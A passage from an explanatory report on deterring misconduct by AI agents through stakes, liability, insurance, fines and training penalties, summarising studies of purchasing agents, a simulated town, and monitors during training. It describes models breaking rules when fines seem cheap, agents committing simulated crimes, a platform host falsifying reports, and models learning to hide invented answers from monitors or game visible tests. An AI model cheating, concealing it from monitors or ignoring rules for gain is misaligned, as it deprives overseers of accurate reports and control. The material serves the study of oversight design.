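When the cost of capital is 2.5%, the stake increases the advantage of honest work over stealing. At 7.5%, the stake reduces the value of honest work by more than it reduces the value of stealing, so the agent still does better by staying honest, but by a smaller margin than without the stake. In the model, this reversal becomes possible once the cost of capital exceeds 1 − β, which is 5% here.

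Gatta and colleagues prove that, in the slow-reputation case, a larger stake never makes cheating worthwhile if it wasn't already. They assume that the fee always exceeds the cost of the locked capital. They leave open what happens when it doesn't, but honest operators would then be working at a loss.

Larger stakes can also lower the quality of honest work. An agent invests in quality to attract more business, but the cost of the capital it must stake makes each extra job less profitable, so it has less reason to invest. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend setting the stake at the minimum that deters cheating and paying interest on it where possible. Their results come from theory and numerical examples, with no data from real markets.

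### Covert security

Cryptographers have built protocols around the same idea. Older definitions of security usually assumed either that everyone follows the protocol or that a cheater will try anything. In 2007 Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell proposed a definition in between, called covert security, which assumes an adversary that is willing to cheat, but not if it is likely to get caught. A protocol that meets this definition guarantees that honest parties will detect an attempt to cheat with at least a stated probability, called the deterrence factor.

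For example, two companies might want to find invoices that a supplier has sent to both of them, without showing each other their accounts. One company prepares ten encrypted copies of a program that makes the comparison. The other opens nine at random to check them, and uses the tenth. If the first company corrupts one copy, it escapes detection only when that copy is left unopened, so the deterrence factor is about 90%. With two copies it would be about 50%. Making undetected cheating almost impossible takes many more copies, and therefore more computation.

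At a deterrence factor of 90%, a penalty of just over $1,667 is enough to deter a $1,500 fraud, but at 50% the penalty has to exceed $3,000. The honest company also needs proof that will convince outsiders, a requirement Gilad Asharov and Claudio Orlandi added to the original definition in 2012.

The claim that parties avoid likely punishment is itself a trust assumption. It fails if a party that cheats can discard its identity, or if cheating once is worth more than the penalty. It may also fail for AI agents, which do not necessarily weigh fines as their owners would.

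### Making the operator pay

An agent has no money of its own unless someone gives it some, so the penalty has to reach a person or an organisation. AgentCity links every agent to an owner who bears its losses. In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026), an agent that delegates a task is also liable for what the sub-agent does. Otherwise an operator could give its riskiest work to an agent with nothing to lose. Baxi's design also caps the total penalties an agent can owe at once, with a higher cap for agents that do better on robustness tests. It admits only tasks whose results software can check.

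Contracts don't cover outsiders, so if the invoice agent emails a supplier's prices to a competitor, the supplier may have to rely on liability law. Under a negligence rule, the supplier has to prove that the company was careless, and most of the evidence is in the company's logs. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful, which gives it a reason to consider whether to use an agent for the task at all, as well as how carefully to run it. But strict liability can discourage useful work if the company pays for every accident while its customers get most of the benefits.

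Liability rules don't work well when the defendant can't pay. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. Suppose an operator has $200,000, and its agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 million in harm. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, but the operator can lose only $200,000, so its expected loss is $2,000 a year. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $5,000 a year on a safeguard that would remove the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent twice its cost in expected harm.

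Compulsory insurance can correct this. A policy covering the full $1 million would cost at least $10,000 a year. If the insurer can verify the safeguard and lower the premium accordingly, the operator saves money by installing it. Insurance can also make operators careless, because the insurer pays for the harm, so insurers usually require the customer to pay the first part of each loss.

Agents are hard to insure because many operators use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. It expects ten claims a year, totaling $1 million. If a faulty model update causes that loss at all 1,000 companies at once, the claims total $100 million. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude losses from generative AI.

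Another remedy is to hold the model's developer liable, since it usually has more money than the operator and is the only party that can retrain the model. The SAFE AI Act, a US proposal, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). As of December 4, 2026, it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. But a developer can't see whether an operator gave the agent a $50,000 daily cap or access to the whole account, and a law that exempted the operator from all liability would remove the operator's reason to set the cap.

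### Harms too large for any bond

Some harms would exceed the assets of every company involved. The United States has dealt with this problem in nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each plant carries private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the plants contribute to a shared fund. The Act caps the owners' liability at the combined total, roughly $16 billion, and leaves Congress to decide on further compensation. The shared fund gives plant owners a reason to care about one another's safety, but the cap means they do not bear the full risk.

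In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that when an AI system causes a smaller harm, courts add punitive damages to account for the disaster it could have caused. Suppose an agent causes $1 million in harm through a fault that had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in harm instead. The court could add $10 million, the expected cost of that larger disaster, to the $1 million in compensation. The developer would then pay for the risk while it could still afford to.

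A penalty based on the risk of a larger accident works only if a smaller one happens first and a court can estimate the odds of the larger one. If the first accident is the disaster, the penalty comes too late. No deposit would cover the loss either, so a government that wants to prevent the disaster has to require safeguards in advance or prohibit the activity.

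## Whether AI agents respond to penalties

A fine deters misconduct only if someone takes it into account. The agent may read about the fine in its instructions and act differently. The operator, who pays the fine, may change the agent's instructions, tools or model. Or the model's developer may apply a penalty during training, so that the next version behaves differently.

### Buying toner under a fine

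In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing agent. Each model chose among five suppliers of printer toner. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest one with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. The uncertified suppliers also delivered sooner and had better reviews. The agent's instructions were to keep costs down, and they also mentioned a state environmental rule on purchases over $1,000.

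The researchers worded the rule as a requirement to use certified suppliers, as a neutral notice that a regulation existed, or as a notice that also said compliance was optional. They also varied the fine and the likelihood of an audit. The small fine was $2,400 with an "unlikely but possible" audit, the medium fine was $4,800 with a "possible" audit, and the large fine was $7,200 with a "likely" audit. The researchers treated those words as chances of 20%, 50% and 80%, which made the expected fines $480, $2,400 and $5,760, compared with the $2,400 saved by breaking the rule.

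Across all wordings and fines, compliance ranged from 43.5% for GLM 4.7 Flash to 89.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. The table lists seven of the models and the percentage of trials in which each complied.

| Model | Requirement, no fine | Requirement, small fine | Requirement, large fine | Notice, no fine | Notice, small fine | Notice, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
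| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 100 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 8 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 92 | 71 | 20 | 96 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 100 | 32 | 0 | 92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 86 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 93 | 19 | 19 | 46 |

### Does a fine become a price?

In 2000 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that parents collected their children late more often after daycare centres introduced a fine for lateness. One explanation is that parents had seen lateness as wrong, but then came to see it as a service they could buy. Okamoto and colleagues think something similar happens with AI agents. Once the instructions mention a fine, the agent compares it with the savings.

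Gemini 3 Flash fits this reading well. Its compliance with the requirement fell from 100% to 34% when the researchers added a small fine, and returned to 100% with a large one. The results for the optional rule also fit. Agents were already free to ignore that rule, so putting a price on ignoring it should raise compliance, and a small fine did so in ten of the twelve models.

But five models always followed the requirement, even when the fine was small. Agents given the small fine were also told that audits were unlikely, so some may have responded to weak enforcement rather than to the size of the fine. The experiment didn't include a small fine with a guaranteed audit, which would separate the two explanations. Comparisons with the neutral notice have a further problem, because the versions with a fine left out a sentence about the legal department wanting staff to know about the rule.

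Replacing the word "fine" gave mixed results. When the researchers called the medium fine a "charge", Gemini's compliance with the neutral notice fell from 64% to 28%, which supports the price reading, but with "surcharge" it was 60%. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, too few to draw firm conclusions from such differences.

Some models that seemed to be calculating costs also did it badly. In one version, the company's board told the agent to minimise costs and to disregard a fine if its expected cost was below the extra cost of complying. With the large fine, a certified supplier was cheaper if the chance of an audit was above one in three, and the agent was told that an audit was likely. Five models, including Gemini and Grok, still chose a certified supplier at most 4% of the time. They apparently followed the general instruction to save money without working out which supplier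 was cheaper.

Other information could affect compliance more than the size of the fine did. With the neutral notice and the small fine, Grok's compliance rose from 8% to 92% when the user mentioned that another office had just paid a fine. In the same setting, an urgent deadline cut every model's compliance to 9% or less, because certified suppliers took at least a week to deliver. Only Qwen returned to 100% when the researchers added an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked.

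The company would pay the fine in this experiment, so the results show how agents treat a risk to their operator, but not whether they respond to penalties of their own. The purchases were simulated, and ten of the twelve models were open models that companies can run themselves, so the figures may not apply to the most capable commercial models. For models like Gemini, the researchers recommend leaving the size of the fine out of the instructions. The invoice company could do that and also have its harness look up the supplier's certificate before paying, which works with any model.

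### Sanctions in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested penalties that fall on the agent itself. In their simulated town, CoordX World, ten agents talk, vote and work, and earn points called Influence that raise their pay. They can also punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. All the agents used the same Grok model, because a Grok town in an earlier simulation had collapsed into violence. The researchers ran four studies totalling 79 runs, and registered their predictions before each study.

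In the strict setting, software refused all 341 attempted crimes before they took effect, so no crimes occurred in any of the 18 runs. This result is expected from a rule that blocks all four crime tools, and it shows that the software worked, not that the agents changed. Signing and recording every action made no clear difference on its own. In another setting, the software allowed a quota of each crime, and in one run the agents used up their quota for intimidation and moved on to punching.

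The second study compared prevention with sanctions. An agent could report a crime at the police station, and the offender lost Influence if the report was proven. One version relied on witnesses, who could prove only some reports, while the other used signed records that could prove any true report. An agent named Anchor, which had the profile instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", committed most of the crimes. The table gives totals over five runs for each setting.

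| Enforcement | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 152 | 39 |
| Sanctions with witnesses | 249 | 18 |
| Sanctions with signed records | 251 | 9 |

Total crime was higher with sanctions than without, but the other nine agents committed fewer crimes, as deterrence theory predicts. Runs with identical rules varied widely, so either change could be due to chance.

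Agents rarely walked to the police station, so the third study let them report crimes from anywhere. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed 233 of the 272 crimes. Typically only one hour of game time passed between a sanction and the same agent's next crime. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

These sanctions were probably too small to be a fair test. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an act of intimidation gained an agent 80 points of Influence and that a proven report took away 210. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so even if every report was proven, the expected loss was 0.33 × 210, or about 69 points. The penalty would have had to exceed about 242 points for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. A larger penalty might not have stopped Anchor, though. When the researchers removed the effects of Influence in some runs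 of the second study, crime did not clearly fall, which suggests that the profile mattered more than the points.

Punishment has worked better in other studies, including one cited by Hyland-Wood and colleagues in which agents broke the law less often when they expected harsher punishment. Agents may respond more to what they are told about a penalty than to receiving one. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) offers weak support for this idea. In a repeated game about contributing to a shared pot, people gave less as the rounds went on, while small Qwen models gave the same amount or more. The paper is a working draft about older models, and these results do not concern punishment.

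### When the host cheats

In the first three studies, one honest program checked every action. The fourth divided the agents among three organisations and let the one that included Anchor run the platform. While this host was honest, there were no crimes.

The researchers then programmed the host to cheat. It let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and filed false reports against the other organisations' agents. Anchor committed 71 crimes. The host rejected all 42 complaints about its agents and upheld all 55 of its own false reports, so innocent agents received 55 sanctions.

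With a shared record, each organisation kept a copy and checked every action itself. An action proposed by one organisation took effect only if all the others accepted it. The host tried the same cheats, but no crime took effect and none of its 55 false reports succeeded.

The agents did little to protect themselves from the dishonest host. Those from the other two organisations filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, although none had succeeded. Nobody proposed removing the host's agents. An operator therefore shouldn't count on its agents to notice that a platform is rigged.

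The result follows largely from the rule that other organisations must approve each action. The researchers did not test whether a dishonest organisation would use the same rule to block everyone else's legitimate actions by refusing to approve them. The agents also had no way to attack the record. All three researchers helped design the system they tested, although they published their code and reported every run.

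### Penalties during training

In reinforcement learning, a developer has an AI attempt many tasks and adjusts it to repeat whatever earned a reward. If a monitor catches the AI cheating, the developer can withhold the reward. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when withholding the reward stops the cheating and when it teaches the AI to hide it.

Suppose a developer trains a model to copy account numbers from letters, some of which are illegible. A completed record earns a reward of 1. The model can read the letter honestly, invent a number openly, or invent one and conceal this by adding a false quotation from the letter. With the penalty in place, the average payoffs are:

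honest work = (1 − w) × (1 − e)

open cheating = 1 − d₁ − k

concealed cheating = 1 − d₂ − k − c

Here w is the model's estimate of the probability that the letter is illegible. The monitor detects open cheating with probability d₁ and concealed cheating with probability d₂. The model's net reward falls by e for honest work, k for cheating and c for concealing it.

Concealed cheating pays more than open cheating if

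d₁ − d₂ > c

In Hochberg's example, the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 10% of concealed cheating, and concealment costs only 0.02, so concealment wins easily. If the model knows that a letter is illegible, honest work earns nothing. The penalty then stops concealed cheating only if

d₂ > 1 − c − k

With k at 0.01, the monitor would have to catch more than 97% of concealed cheating.

For other letters, the outcome depends on how confident the model is that the letter is legible. With e at 0.05, honest work yields 0.95 on a letter that is certainly legible, and concealed cheating yields 0.87. Concealed cheating yields more once the chance that the letter is illegible exceeds 1 − 0.87/0.95, or about 8%. The penalty therefore restores the incentive for honest work on easy letters, but on difficult ones the model still does better by cheating and hiding it.

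This can look like success to the developer. In the example, 30% of tasks are impossible, and the model can identify them. After the penalty, the share of tasks that the monitor flags falls from 29% to 3%, but the model still cheats on 30%. A separate monitor not used in training can reveal the problem if it is better at catching concealed cheating. A monitor that catches 60% of such cheating would flag 18% of tasks.

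A fine on top of the lost reward helps only if it is very large. In the example, it would have to exceed 8.7 times the reward, or 17.4 times if the monitor also flags 5% of honest work. If the monitor flags honest work as often as concealed cheating, no fine is enough.

### Rewarding honest reports

The developer can also reward the model for reporting that a letter is illegible. To discourage false reports, the developer checks some reports and gives no reward for those it finds to be false. The table compares the model's options when a report earns a reward of 1.

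| Option | Letter certainly legible | 20% chance it is illegible | Letter certainly illegible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Report, if the developer checks 20% of reports | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Report, if the developer checks 14% of reports | 0.86 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

If the developer checks 20% of reports, the model does best by concealing when the chance that a letter is illegible is between about 8% and 35%. If the developer checks about 14% of reports, the model never does best by concealing. Checking more reports can therefore lead to more concealment, because it makes reporting riskier when the model is unsure. But if the developer checks fewer than 5%, the model gains by reporting every letter as illegible. The right rate is hard to find because it depends on how often the monitor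 misses concealed cheating, which the developer doesn't know.

The order of the changes also mattered when Hochberg simulated training with a small neural network. When the penalty and the reward for reports began together, concealed cheating still dominated on impossible tasks in 50 of 100 runs. When the reward came first, 98 of 100 runs ended in honest reporting.

A more direct remedy is to stop rewarding cheating. If the developer compares each account number with the correct one, the agent gets no reward for an invented number, even when the monitor misses it. This requires training tasks with known answers.

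Nobody has tested these thresholds on real language models, and experiments with training penalties have had mixed results. In one experiment that Hochberg cites, models trained against an inaccurate lie detector deceived in over 85% of their responses, while models trained against a more accurate one answered honestly.

Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs in which coding models earned rewards for passing a visible test and could lose them if a detector found signs of deception. Models did much worse on hidden tests than on the visible one in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty and in 13 of 90 with the strongest penalty, so the penalties seem to have helped. But the detector's scores were misleading, since 75 of the 119 runs with low deception scores still had a gap of more than ten percentage points between the visible test and the full set. According to Hochberg, OpenAI leaves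 rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample, because a penalty might teach models to conceal what they do.

### Training the auditor as well

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from training the monitor alongside the model. A solver model writes a program or declines the task, and an auditor model can write a test that it predicts the program will fail.

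The solver has a reason to be honest if

p × (a − m) > Ω

where p is the chance of an audit, a the reward for acceptable work, m the lower reward after an audit finds an error, and Ω the gain from giving a persuasive wrong answer. This is the usual condition for deterrence, but p now depends on the auditor's own incentives. Suppose the auditor earns ten points for catching an error and each audit costs one. Once more than 90% of programs are correct, auditing loses points on average. The auditor then learns to audit less, and wrong answers start to pay again.

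Fixed rewards therefore can't keep the solver honest while audits remain rare. Agarwal and colleagues instead used a program that switched among eight sets of rewards during training, favouring those that had recently produced good results on separate problems. The share of tasks on which the solver gave a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%, whereas with fixed rewards it ended at about 60%.

On 400 problems from a different collection, the solver gave wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% for a solver trained with a simple fixed reward. But it declined to answer far more often and solved fewer problems. The researchers trained one small model once per method, so part of the difference could be luck.

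The experiment is compatible with Hochberg's warning. The researchers ran every program against tests with known answers, so they could penalise errors that the auditor missed. Hochberg's model also predicts honest work when concealment earns nothing. In another test, a solver trained without an auditor and rewarded for declining came to decline almost everything, much like a model that earns rewards for reports nobody checks.

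### Designing for each kind of response

If the invoice agent responds to penalties, the company has to measure the response with the exact model and wording it will use. Twenty-five trials without a violation are consistent with a true violation rate of up to 11%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a violation, and the company should repeat them whenever the model changes. A warning about penalties is then a useful extra safeguard against conduct that software can't check in advance, such as sending a supplier a misleading message.

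If only operators respond to fines, the agent doesn't need to know about the fine, but the fine has to be large enough to change the operator's decisions. In the toner experiment, each violation saved $2,400 and the expected small fine was $480, so the operator gained $1,920. Over 100 purchases, violations would gain the operator about $108,000 with a model that complied 43.5% of the time, and about $20,000 with one that complied 89.5% of the time. The small fine would leave the operator better off with the less compliant model. With the large fine, the same violations would cost the operator about $190,000 and $35,000, which gives it a reason to switch models or add a check to the harness. None of these experiments tested what real operators do. Regulators would also need records that the operator can't rewrite, since the cheating host in CoordX World was an operator.

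Sometimes neither the agent nor its owner will respond to penalties, for instance when the agent ignores them and the owner is anonymous or bankrupt. Others then have to refuse the harmful action, as a bank does when it enforces a spending cap. Taking away permissions after a violation, instead of imposing a fine, also helps. Anchor could still try to commit crimes after each of its 54 sanctions. Removing its crime tools after the first sanction would have stopped those crimes, whatever instructions its profile contained.

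Software can't block every harm this way, because a permitted message may still mislead its reader. At the invoice company, the clerk limits the damage from such a message by phoning about each new account number.
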